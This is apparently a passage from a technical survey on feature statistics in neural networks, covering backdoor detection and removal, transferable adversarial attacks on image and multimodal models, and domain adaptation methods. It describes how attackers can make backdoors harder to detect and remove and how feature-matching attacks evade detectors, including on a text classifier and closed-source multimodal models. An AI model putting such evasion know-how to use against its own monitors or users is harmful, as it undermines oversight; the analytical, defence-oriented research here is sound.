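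Beatrix can also detect individual triggered images. In a test where half the images carried dynamic triggers, it caught 99.8% of the triggered traffic signs and 99.0% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images.

These results fit the argument about correlations but don't isolate the effect of correlations, because Beatrix differs from SCAn in its higher powers, ranges and kernel test as well as its use of products. Products of different channels also added very little in Sastry and Oore's experiment with diagonals, which is a reason for caution. The main comparison leaves out spectral signatures, although Ma and colleagues expect such methods to fail on dynamic backdoors.

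Beatrix worked less well on speech and text than on images. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 77.5% of speech recordings whose trigger was a burst of noise. On a toxic-comment classifier, it caught 89.8% of texts whose trigger was look-alike characters, but only 75.2% when the trigger was a generated sentence that differed from text to text. Ma and colleagues also trained models to make the features of triggered and normal images overlap. This eventually made Beatrix ineffective, but it also reduced the models' accuracy.

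### Hiding a backdoor or making it survive repair

A backdoor that escapes detection may still be removed, because the model's owner can briefly retrain the model on trusted data as a precaution. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that researchers underestimate defences by studying detection and repair separately. An attacker who adds more tampered images makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

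The detector examines a whole model and searches for a pattern that changes the model's answers before repair but not after it. It doesn't use Gram matrices or feature moments. With five tampered images in CIFAR-10, a simple trigger worked 69% of the time and the detector's AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 20 images, the trigger worked 99% of the time, but the AUROC rose to 0.80.

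Repair also reduced accuracy more when the attacker had added more tampered images. The loss on normal images was about one percentage point with ten tampered images and nearly two points with 2,000. Lukas and Kerschbaum count a model as repaired when the trigger works at most 5% of the time. Using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, they repaired CIFAR-10 models with each of six published kinds of backdoor. For ImageNet models, they needed 2.5%.

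The mixing rule suggests a similar trade-off for spectral signatures. Cutting the tampered share from 5% to 1% shrinks the factor ε(1 − ε) from 0.0475 to 0.0099, so the tampered images affect the covariance less, but the backdoor may also become easier to remove. The smaller share wouldn't affect Beatrix in the same way when it judges single inputs, because it compares each one with trusted images and doesn't need many triggered examples.

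An attacker who controls the training process, and not just some of the data, is less bound by this trade-off and can make a backdoor harder both to detect and to remove. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's test of such an attack, the trigger still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, while the detector's AUROC was no higher than 0.66. Backdoors in CLIP were easy to detect but hard to remove, and full repair sometimes lowered accuracy by up to eight points.

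### The cost of higher orders

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct Gram entries, or about 1.3 million across the ten orders Sastry and Oore use, and the detector stores two limits for each entry and class. They reduced this by summing each row of the matrix, which leaves 512 numbers per order. The results changed by less than half a percentage point, so they used row sums for their published figures. Each row sum adds up one channel's products with all the channels, so two images can have the same row sums even if their individual correlations differ.

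The Gram formula raises the power without ever combining more than two channels, so it produces far fewer entries than full third-order statistics. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the independent and product sources from the first section, which differ only in the product of three features and have the same expected entries at every order.

Using more orders also takes more time. Beatrix took 8.9 microseconds per image with one order and 78.5 with nine. The false-positive rate stopped improving after about four orders, so Ma and colleagues used four in their comparisons. Sastry and Oore found that higher orders improved detection in 24 of 28 cases but made it worse for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

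High moments are harder to estimate because a few extreme values dominate them. For a Gaussian feature with mean 0, estimating the average eighth power to a given relative accuracy takes about 91 times as many samples as estimating the average square. Taking the fourth root, as the order-4 formula does, reduces this ratio to about six.

Estimating even the ordinary covariance can require a lot of data. For their procedure to work, Tran and colleagues require a number of examples proportional to the number of features divided by the tampered share, times a logarithm. With 512 features and a share of 5%, the ratio alone is 10,240, while a class in CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 genuine training images. Ma and colleagues avoid estimating a covariance between Gram entries, because 30 images per class would be far too few. They treat each entry separately, so Beatrix can miss an image whose entries are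 all normal individually but unusual in combination.

Checking so many entries also makes false alarms likely. If a range covers the lowest and highest of N normal images, a new normal image falls outside it with probability 2/(N + 1). With 5,000 images per class, this probability is 0.04%, but across 131,328 entries that means about 53 violations per image. With 30 images per class, the expected number is about 8,500. A detector that raised an alarm at the first violation would flag nearly every image, so both methods combine the scores and set a threshold on the result. Beatrix's ranges are much wider, since 10 MADs is about 6.7 standard deviations for a Gaussian.

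The spectral signatures method always removes some genuine images. If the defender allows for 250 tampered images, it removes 375 from every class, including at least 125 genuine ones from the infected class and 375 from each clean class. This hardly affected accuracy in Tran and colleagues' experiments, but losing that many images might do more harm in a small dataset.

When Beatrix checks single inputs, the share of its flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare triggers are. If 100 out of 10,000 comments contained the generated trigger sentence, Beatrix at its measured rates would flag about 75 of them, along with 495 harmless comments.

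## Feature statistics in adversarial examples and in training against them

An adversarial example is an input changed to make a network give a wrong answer, usually by a perturbation too faint for people to notice. Unlike planting a backdoor, making one doesn't require access to the network's training. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

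To find the perturbation, the attacker works out how each pixel affects the network's output, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats, never moving a pixel more than a fixed amount from its original value. In a feature-space targeted attack, the attacker targets another picture's features instead of the output, choosing a real picture of a dog and a layer of the network, then adjusting the cat picture until its features at that layer resemble the dog's. This attack matches the hidden features of a single image, whereas the class-level pixel edits of Belrose and colleagues matched statistics across a whole class.

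Attackers often can't inspect the network they want to fool, so they make the perturbation on their own source network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim network.

### Comparing features regardless of position

Inkawhich and colleagues measured the difference between two pictures' features position by position in *Feature space perturbations yield more transferable adversarial examples* (2019). Gao, Cheng and colleagues object to this in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021), because moving a cat from the left of a picture to the right doesn't change what the picture shows.

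Suppose a channel responds to ears, and its values at four positions are 5, 0, 0, 0 in one picture and 0, 0, 0, 5 in another. Comparing the values position by position gives a squared distance of 25 + 25 = 50, although the pictures differ only in where the ear is. The channel's mean and variance are the same in both pictures, so comparing them gives a difference of zero.

Gao and colleagues propose two losses of this kind:

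- The pairwise loss is the maximum mean discrepancy between the two pictures' feature vectors. They tried a linear kernel (which compares channel means), a quadratic kernel (Gram matrices) and a Gaussian kernel (moments of every order).
- The global loss adds up the differences between the two pictures' channel means and between their channel variances.

With the quadratic kernel, the attack amounts to the style transfer of Gatys and colleagues at one layer, without the content loss and with a strict limit on how much the pixel values can change. Scrambling the positions of the dog's features would not change the loss.

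### Success on other networks

Gao and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target category. They changed each pixel by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, about 18 of the 255 brightness levels. They used each of four networks in turn as the source and the other three as victims. The table shows the average percentage of images that the three victims assigned to the target category. Random guessing would give 0.1%. MI-FGSM, in the last row, is an ordinary attack that aims at the source network's output and ignores its inner features.

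| What the attack compares | From DenseNet-121 | From ResNet-50 | From Inception-v3 | From VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features position by position | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Channel means and variances | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Linear kernel | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Quadratic kernel | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gaussian kernel | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Output only (MI-FGSM) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

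The quadratic kernel and the global loss both beat the position-by-position distance for all 12 pairs of networks. This supports the argument about position, but each method's loss also determined its target picture. Of 20 candidates in the category, each method used the one furthest from the original under its own loss. For the position-by-position distance, this tended to be a picture with a dog on the opposite side, which made that method's task harder.

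With the quadratic kernel, Gao and colleagues' attack gained an average of 1.15 percentage points over MI-FGSM, the strongest of three earlier attacks, though it did slightly worse than MI-FGSM when VGG-19 was the source model. Their summary reports larger gains of up to 6.92 points, and 1.70 on average. The first figure compares the attack with the weakest of the three, and the second matches a comparison with the average of all three.

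Comparing more moments did not make the attack stronger. The Gaussian kernel did worse than the quadratic one throughout. Gao and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the quadratic kernel so that it would compare means as well, but the attack succeeded less often as the constant grew. The Gram matrix does not separate mean from variance, but this evidently did not weaken the attack.

The quadratic attack often failed on the source network too. With ResNet-50 as the source, DenseNet-121 gave the target label to 7.4% of all images, but to 14.9% of those that had fooled ResNet-50. These rates imply that the attack fooled ResNet-50 on at most half the images. With Inception-v3 as the source, the upper bound is about a quarter, whereas MI-FGSM fooled its source network nearly every time. Bringing one layer's statistics closer to those of a target-class image, within the limit on pixel changes,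 does not guarantee that the network will assign the target label.

How well the perturbations transferred depended heavily on the choice of layer. Perturbations made on DenseNet-121 transferred better from deeper layers, while those made on the other three networks transferred best from a layer near the middle. The best layer hardly depended on the victim network, so an attacker could choose it without knowing the victim. At most layers, all the pooled losses did better than the position-by-position distance.

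The choice of target also affected how often the attack transferred. The quadratic attack transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 for 38.0% of images when the target was the category that the network already ranked second most likely, for 11.2% when it was the 100th most likely, and for 1.7% when it was the least likely of the 1,000.

### Transfer between models since 2021

Newer attacks transfer far more often. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many of them on the same 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the source. Clean Feature Mixup produced the target label on Inception-v3 for 46.9% of images, compared with 1.4% for Gao and colleagues' best attack from ResNet-50. The two tests used different images and targets, and the newer one allowed 300 steps instead of 20, but these differences seem unlikely to explain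 such a large gap.

Clean Feature Mixup randomly mixes features from other, unaltered images into those of the attacked image during the attack. The perturbation has to work despite this interference, which makes it less dependent on peculiarities of the source network. L2T, which transforms the image during the attack, did even better, with success rates from 41.5% to 93.6% across seven undefended victim models.

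Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on the output, but their results support this only for Clean Feature Mixup. Another feature-based method, which fine-tunes an existing adversarial example at a middle layer, had an average success rate of 13.3% over all the networks tested, compared with 14.8% for an attack that raises the output score of the target category. Defences also stopped most of these attacks. Clean Feature Mixup succeeded on less than 1% of images against four of the five defences, but on 54.2% against the fifth.

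Whether an attack transfers to other networks also depends on where the attacker makes the change. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes changes to the input from changes made directly to a network's internal features. In its image experiments, some changes to features fooled one classifier as well as standard attacks did, but failed on others. Different networks encode the same picture in different coordinates, so a change to features transfers only if those coordinates are sufficiently aligned. Gao and colleagues' attack can transfer because it changes the pixels and uses features only to guide that change.

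*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations fool a wider range of networks when they are made on an adversarially trained network, which has learned from adversarial examples as well as normal ones. The paper suggests this is because such networks rely on more meaningful parts of the image, which other networks also use. Defending one network this way may therefore help attackers fool others.

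Recent attacks on models that combine images and text still try to match features without tying them to fixed positions. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses optimal transport to choose which local features of the two images to match. The paper proves that this beats matching them uniformly, but only for a single step and under conditions on how the source and victim respond.

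*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) argues that a single target picture represents a concept less well the more the concept's examples vary, so its attack targets a collection of examples instead. The same objection applies to Gao and colleagues' attack, because one dog picture's channel means and variances can be quite unusual for dogs.

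### What attacks do to means and standard deviations

An attack may change feature moments even if the attacker doesn't target them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18. For each image, they computed every channel's mean and standard deviation over positions, then averaged each statistic over the 512 channels to get two numbers per image.

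Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried two attacks. PGD takes repeated gradient steps; here it took 100 and could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Both attacks made the images more alike in the mean and standard deviation of their features. Under PGD, the average of the feature means hardly moved, but their spread across images shrank as the attack went on. The standard deviations became smaller on average and less varied. The paper plots these shifts as curves but doesn't report their sizes.

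This is consistent with the wider spread of adversarial features that Zhou and colleagues found with their batch tests, because an average over 512 channels can vary less from image to image while the full feature vectors move further apart in other directions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also claim to prove that attacks shrink these spreads "with a high probability". They assume that every attacked image is a weighted average of clean ones, reasoning that an attack usually pushes an image towards another class. This assumption is doubtful for faint noise, which can contain fine patterns stronger than any in the clean images. No weighted average of those images could reproduce such patterns.

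The conclusion doesn't follow even if the assumption holds. Suppose four clean images have feature means of −1, 0, 0 and 1, and an attack changes them to −0.9, −0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Each new value is a weighted average of the old ones, and the overall mean is still 0, but the variance rises from 0.5 to 0.81. The measured curves are better evidence than the proof, though they come from one dataset and one adversarially trained network.

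### Randomising the statistics as a defence

The defence, called FSU, tries to undo the shrinkage by adding noise to each image's feature statistics. It works on a batch of images at one layer:

1. Compute each channel's mean and standard deviation for every image.
2. Measure how much these means and standard deviations vary across the batch.
3. Add random Gaussian noise to each mean and standard deviation, in proportion to that variation.
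4. Rescale and shift the channel to its new mean and standard deviation, as AdaIN does with those of a style image.

Noise of the usual strength doubles the variance of the means across the batch. But the noise is independent of the attack, so it doesn't bring any particular image back to its original mean. The batch can regain a normal spread while the means of many images move further from their original values.

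The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three ways of using FSU, each with a different network.

| Use of FSU | Attack | Accuracy without FSU | Accuracy with FSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary training and in testing | None | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| | PGD, 10 steps | 5.3% | 69.0% |
| Added to an adversarially trained network for testing | None | 85.1% | 84.5% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 0.5% | 83.7% |
| To fine-tune an adversarially trained network | None | 84.0% | 83.0% |
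| | PGD, 100 steps | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| | AutoAttack | 46.8% | 47.1% |

The test behind the rise from 0.5% to 83.7% is weak. Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a setting that lets it stop as soon as an image crosses the boundary between two classes. Fresh noise at prediction time can easily push such an image back. The noise also makes each gradient unreliable. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws, which they don't report doing. They also ran each of these stronger tests only once.

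Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was sometimes slightly higher than accuracy on clean images, which is another warning sign. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack that raises accuracy is not working properly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues leave this result for future study.

The hardest test in the paper is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Across 15 noise settings, the fine-tuned network's accuracy ranged from 45.4% to 47.1%. The best setting raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, and some settings lowered it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack succeeds because part of it targets each wrong class in turn, and channel means and standard deviations carry too little information about direction to counter that. They report no AutoAttack result for the version that scored 83.7%, so its real robustness is unknown.

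The benefit also seems to come from the noise at test time, not from anything the network learns. When FSU was used only during training, accuracy on handwritten digits under a simple one-step attack was about the same as without it. An adaptive evaluation, which matters as much here as for anomaly detectors, would need to account for the test-time noise.

### Exchanging moments between training images

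Moments can change a network's answer only if they carry information about the class. *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how much they carry, using a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When the network received only the means and standard deviations of its first-layer features, its error rate was 54.4%, compared with 26.3% for the complete features and 99% for guessing. When it received everything except these moments, the error rate was 41.0%.

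Li, Wu and colleagues used different moments from those in style transfer. They averaged across channels at each position, which gives one mean and one standard deviation per position. The means form one small greyscale picture and the standard deviations another, and the object's outline is still visible in both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network can recognise objects from statistics pooled over the whole image.

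The training method Moment Exchange replaces the moments of one image's features with those of another's. If a cat's features receive an aeroplane's moments, the training target gives "cat" a weight of 0.9 and "aeroplane" a weight of 0.1. This discourages the network from ignoring either the moments or the rest of the feature information.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.3% |
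| Labels mixed, moments unchanged | 26.0% |
| Moments exchanged at each position, labels unmixed | 26.3% |
| Moments exchanged at each position, labels mixed | 25.5% |
| Moments exchanged for each channel, labels mixed | 25.7% |

Exchanging moments without mixing the labels gave no improvement. The last row uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel over positions, as AdaIN does, so it is the most relevant to matching an anomaly to its surroundings. It improves on label mixing alone by 0.3 points, but this could be chance, since each was run only three times and the standard errors are about 0.12 points. On ImageNet, the position-based version reduced a ResNet-50's error from 23.1% to 21.9%. There, the best label weight for the image that supplied the moments was between 0.1 and 0.3, which suggests that the normalised features carry most of the class information.

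### Changing a label and passing a detector

An attacker who gives a cat picture the feature statistics of a dog picture wants the classifier to label it "dog". Someone hiding an anomaly wants a detector to give it a low score, and may not care how the classifier labels it. Borji's adaptive images, for instance, passed the Mahalanobis detector, and almost all kept their original label.

An exact match at one layer could evade a detector without fooling the classifier. If the cat picture had exactly the dog picture's channel means, a detector that stores only the distribution of those means would give both pictures the same score. The classifier's later layers use the whole grid of features, so they could still recognise the cat. The exception is the last layer of a network such as ResNet-50, where equal means would give both pictures the same label because the network averages each channel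 over all positions before classifying.

An approximate match can produce the intended classification and still be detectable. A classifier outputs "dog" when that category has the highest score, even if the features are unlike those of any real dog, and a Mahalanobis detector could flag that mismatch. Gao and colleagues did not run a detector on their images, so their success rates don't measure how many would have gone undetected.

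Changing the label can also change the detector's reference set. If an attack makes the network classify a cat picture as a dog, a detector like Sastry and Oore's compares the picture's features with those of dogs, so features that are normal for a cat may reveal the attack.

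## Domain adaptation, which aligns two data sources on purpose

Domain adaptation changes the features of a whole dataset to help a classifier, whereas an adversarial attack changes the features of one picture to mislead it. Suppose a company has labelled product photographs (the source) and wants to recognise the same products in unlabelled webcam pictures (the target). A classifier trained on the source often does badly on the target, because differences in lighting, background and camera affect the features. Moment matching can remove some of these differences. It needs no target labels, because computing a mean or covariance doesn't require knowing what the pictures show.

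Alignment can hide a real difference between the two data sources, such as a kind of object that is unusually common or rare in the target. The target's mean may differ because of the camera or because the target contains different things, and the mean and covariance alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Aligning covariances

Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe a simple method called CORAL:

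1. Scale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 in each dataset.
2. Whiten the source features and colour them with the target's covariance: x_new = √C_T · (√C_S)⁻¹ · x.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the new source features and their original labels.
4. Apply it to the target features.

The second step uses the same whitening and colouring as style transfer, but with one vector per image instead of one per position. Sun and colleagues give the example of a target made up of Western films, where most people wear hats. "Head" and "hat" features would be correlated in the target, and CORAL gives the source the same correlation.

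In practice, Sun and colleagues add 1 to every variance before taking the matrix roots, because dividing by a variance near zero is unstable. This makes the match quite loose. If two features have a correlation of 0 in the source and 0.8 in the target, the transformed source features have a correlation of only 0.4. They found that accuracy was similar with and without this adjustment, so the method doesn't seem to need an exact match.

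CORAL raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 46.7% on ten categories of office objects from four image collections, using 800 hand-designed features. Each collection served in turn as the source, with the others as targets. The best competing method reached 45.9%. The largest gain, from 56.4% to 85.9%, was for a classifier trained on photographs from a good camera and tested on webcam pictures.

A related experiment on locating objects in pictures shows how much the choice of covariance can matter. The classifier uses a stored mean and covariance for the background. Its average precision on webcam pictures was 66.5% when both came from the training photographs and 37.7% when they came from 10,000 general photographs. Sun and colleagues say that performance tends to fall as the stored statistics get further from the correct ones, but the size of a mismatch evidently doesn't determine how much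 harm it does. Statistics from computer-drawn grey objects were twice as far from the correct ones as those from the general photographs, yet they gave 62.1%.

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, built the alignment into the training of a neural network. At each step the network processes a batch of source images and a batch of target images, and a loss compares the covariances of their features:

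CORAL loss = (1/4d²) Σᵢⱼ (Cᵢⱼ − C′ᵢⱼ)²

where d is the number of features, C is the source covariance and C′ is the target covariance. With two features of variance 1, and correlations of 0 and 0.8, the two off-diagonal entries each contribute 0.64. The loss is 1.28/16 = 0.08. Training minimises the classification error on the source plus a constant times this loss.

Both parts are necessary. A network that gave every image the same features would have a CORAL loss of zero and couldn't classify anything. The CORAL loss also ignores the feature means, so adding a constant to every target feature doesn't change it.

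On a similar collection with 31 categories and three image sources, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. This gain is much smaller than CORAL's with hand-designed features, perhaps because a network trained on ImageNet already ignores many differences between cameras. When Sun and Saenko trained without the CORAL loss, the distance between the covariances became more than 100 times as large.

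These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (Chaddad, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.6% on the same collection with SSRT, a transformer-based method.

### Adding higher moments

*Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning* (Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the distance that Kalischek and colleagues later used for style transfer. The paper adds this distance to the classification loss in place of the CORAL loss, and matches the first five moments of each feature. Unlike CORAL, this includes moments above the second order but leaves out the covariances between features.

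They first tested it on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. They trained a small network to tell good reviews from bad ones in one category, then measured its accuracy in another. The table shows the average accuracy over the 12 pairs of categories.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.2% |
| Adversarial training (DANN) | 76.3% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, Gaussian kernel | 78.1% |
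| Autoencoder with a form of maximum mean discrepancy | 78.4% |
| Central moment discrepancy | 79.8% |

Zellinger and colleagues took the figures for DANN and the autoencoder from earlier papers, so the comparison with maximum mean discrepancy is the most reliable. That comparison may understate the practical advantage of central moment discrepancy, which used the same settings throughout. Maximum mean discrepancy did well only after a search for the right kernel width and weight, which is awkward without target labels. Central moment discrepancy also takes less computation, because the amount grows in proportion to the number of examples rather than to its square.

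Matching only the mean, or only the mean and variance, gave worse accuracy on many of the pairs than matching higher orders as well. Once the third order was included, adding more orders changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. One reason is that higher orders can contribute less to the distance. Zellinger and colleagues prove an upper limit on each order's contribution, and the limit for the fifth is about 30% of the limit for the second.

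On the 31 office categories, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.9%. The original CORAL raised it from 75.5% to 76.3%, but with features from a different network, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the higher moments.

Researchers have also used central moment discrepancy purely as a measurement. *Knowledge-Infused Prompting* (2023), which generates artificial clinical texts with language models, uses it to compare collections of text. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that the estimated discrepancy approaches the true value as the number of examples grows.

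### A comparison on gamma-ray spectra

*Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) provides a recent comparison. A gamma-ray spectrum counts the photons detected at each energy, and its peaks reveal which radioactive isotopes are present. Labeled measured spectra are scarce, so Lalor and colleagues trained networks on about 1.4 million simulated spectra of 32 isotopes. In two tests, the target data were measured spectra, 15,091 from a lanthanum bromide detector and 10,440 from a sodium iodide detector. In a third, harder test, the target spectra came from a different simulator, and each could mix up to 14 of 55 isotopes.

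They tried seven methods on five network designs, with ten runs each. The table shows averages over the five designs. The first two columns of numbers give accuracy, and the last gives how closely the predicted mixture agreed with the true one, where 100% is perfect.

| Method | What it does | Lanthanum bromide | Sodium iodide | Simulated mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | 76.7% | 76.4% | 64.2% |
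| DANN | trains features to defeat a classifier that separates source from target | 91.4% | 89.7% | 67.1% |
| DAN | matches features by maximum mean discrepancy | 88.4% | 88.7% | 64.3% |
| Deep CORAL | matches covariances | 86.3% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| SimCLR | makes features stable under noise | 85.3% | 86.3% | 61.6% |
| ADDA | like DANN, with a separate network for the target | 83.2% | 82.1% | 65.0% |
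| DeepJDOT | matches features and labels by optimal transport | 80.9% | 84.2% | 57.4% |
| Mean Teacher | makes predictions stable under noise | 78.5% | 79.3% | 57.8% |

Deep CORAL ranked third on both measured datasets, but its rank depended heavily on the network. It was the best method for the convolutional network, with 93.7% on lanthanum bromide versus 80.0% without adaptation. Lalor and colleagues suggest that covariances suit the local correlations in convolutional features. With the other four designs, it ranked third to sixth. On the simulated mixtures, Deep CORAL did worse than no adaptation with three of the five designs.

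Alignment can improve recognition. Without adaptation, one network identified only 17% of potassium-40 spectra because it relied on an X-ray peak that the lanthanum bromide detector itself produces. After adaptation with DAN, it used the isotope's own peak, and accuracy rose to 83%.

But better accuracy did not always come with visibly better alignment. When Lalor and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, alignment clearly improved for the simulated mixtures, but the score rose only modestly. For the measured spectra, alignment improved less visibly and the score rose more. A two-dimensional plot can easily miss the directions that matter to a classifier, so this isn't strong evidence that alignment was irrelevant.

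### When the class shares differ

The main objection to all these methods is that matching two datasets as a whole can mismatch the classes within them, as an example with one feature shows.

Suppose that in both the source and the target, the first class has a mean of 0, the second has a mean of 1, and both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. The classifier's threshold is 0.5, so it makes an error only when a value falls more than 2.5 standard deviations from its class mean toward the other class, which happens about 0.6% of the time. There is no camera difference to correct, and the classifier already works on the target.

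Now suppose the second class makes up half of the source but only a tenth of the target. The source mean is 0.5 and the target mean is 0.1. To match them, an alignment method adds 0.4 to every target feature. The first class moves to 0.4, only half a standard deviation below the threshold, and 31% of it is misclassified. Since the first class is nine tenths of the target, the overall error is about 28%.

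Matching the variance doesn't fix this. The spread between the classes makes the source variance 0.29 and the target variance 0.13, so the method also stretches the target features by a factor of 1.49.

| What the method matches | Mean of first class | Mean of second class | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Mean | 0.40 | 1.40 | 28% |
| Mean and variance | 0.35 | 1.84 | 28% |
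| Variance only | −0.05 | 1.44 | 3% |

The last row is closest to the Deep CORAL loss, which ignores means. It increases the error less here, but still makes it about five times as large. The original CORAL scales both datasets to mean 0, so it has the full problem. It moves the source instead of the target, but retraining the classifier on the moved source leads to the same 28%.

Perfect alignment would be even worse. If the source and target features had exactly the same distribution, the classifier would have to choose the second class equally often in both. The true shares of that class are 50% and 10%, so the two error rates would have to add up to at least 40%. A classifier with a source error of 0.6% would misclassify at least 39.4% of the target.

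Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a limit that also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (√J_labels − √J_features)²

Here J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The limit applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. For shares of 50% and 10%, J_labels is about 0.147, so perfect alignment implies a total error of at least 7.3%. This is much weaker than the 40% from the direct argument, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit isn't always the tightest. It is still useful because it shows that the minimum error rises as the features become more alike, whichever method aligns them.

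They also trained DANN on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits in which the shares of the ten digits differ. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The theory predicts this pattern, although overfitting to the source could produce a similar decline.

Equal class shares don't guarantee success either. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the source lies between −1 and 0, with class 1 in its upper half, and the target lies between 1 and 2, with class 1 in its lower half. A single rule can classify both correctly. Adding 1 to the source and subtracting 1 from the target aligns them perfectly between 0 and 1. But class 1 is still the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so a classifier that labels every source point correctly now gets every target point wrong.

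*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a similar example, in which the labelled source data and unlabelled target data don't determine which feature a network should keep. Two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target, and the class depends only on the sign of the second. Either feature alone is perfectly aligned and classifies the source perfectly, but a network that keeps the first misclassifies the whole target, while one that keeps the second classifies all of it correctly.

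These examples are compatible with the gains on real data, but they show that those gains depend on the classes lining up when the datasets do. This is often roughly true when the only difference between the datasets is a camera or a simulator. In the examples Johansson and colleagues studied, where the class shares differed and the datasets partly overlapped, training on the source alone often did better than alignment.

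### Aligning each class separately

The natural remedy for unequal class shares is to align each class in the source with the same class in the target. In the one-feature example, each class already has the same mean in both, so this method would change nothing and the error would stay at 0.6%.

If the features of every class have the same distribution in the source and target, the error rates on the two add up to at most twice the source error of the worst class, as Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) show in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. Matching the features class by class is difficult because nobody knows which target inputs belong to which class.

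They reweight the source, giving each example a weight equal to its class's share in the target divided by its share in the source. In the example, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the first class and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the second. The weighted source mean is then 0.1, the same as the target mean, so matching the means requires no shift.

The weights require the target shares, which someone may know from elsewhere, for example from how common a disease is. Otherwise they have to be estimated from the classifier's own predictions. In the example, the classifier assigns 10.5% of the target to the second class. Its mistakes on the source show how often it confuses the classes, and correcting for them gives the true share of 10%. With many classes, the same correction is

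w = C⁻¹μ

where w lists the weights, μ lists how often the classifier predicts each class on the target, and C is a table of its predictions against the true classes on the source. (This C is not a covariance.) Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve a constrained version of the equation, because inverting C can be unstable and can produce negative weights.

The correction assumes that each class already looks the same in both datasets. If an earlier alignment had wrongly shifted the target by 0.4, the classifier would assign 38% of it to the second class, and the corrected estimate would also be 38%. The method can therefore preserve an error it is supposed to prevent, so it is important to have a good starting point and some reason to believe that the classifier makes similar mistakes on both datasets.

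Tachet des Combes and colleagues added the weights to three existing methods, including DANN, and report better results than with the originals, especially when the class shares differed greatly. Chaddad and colleagues describe a form of maximum mean discrepancy weighted in a similar way, which also improved on the unweighted version.

### Rare groups in the target

A rare group in the target is an anomaly if the source contains few or no examples of it. The effect of alignment on such a group depends on the group's size and on whether the method is linear.

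Suppose normal inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both the source and the target, and the target also contains a group of anomalies centered at 10. A detector fitted to the source flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the anomalies make up 1% of the target, they raise its mean to 0.1 and roughly double its variance. Matching the target's mean and variance to the source's then moves the group from 10 to about 7.0, and the detector still flags it. If the anomalies make up 10% of the target, the group moves to about 2.8, and the detector misses most of them.

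It wouldn't help the detector much if the anomalies started further away. By the mixing rule from the first section, the mean of a group that makes up a fraction p of the dataset can't be more than √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the overall mean, however extreme the group is. The limit is 3 for a group that makes up 10% of the data and about 9.9 for one that makes up 1%. Matching the mean and variance of a single feature therefore hides large groups of anomalies more easily than small ones.

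A network trained to align features is less predictable, because it can move a small group independently of everything else. To match the whole distribution exactly, it would have to give every target input, including anomalies unlike anything in the source, the features of normal source inputs. Matching only the covariance doesn't require this. A distant group making up 1% of the target inputs can still add to the loss by inflating the variance, so training may pull it closer to the normal inputs, but it doesn't have to end up among them. Unlike an invertible linear map, the network can also give different inputs the same features, so it may lose the information that made the group unusual.

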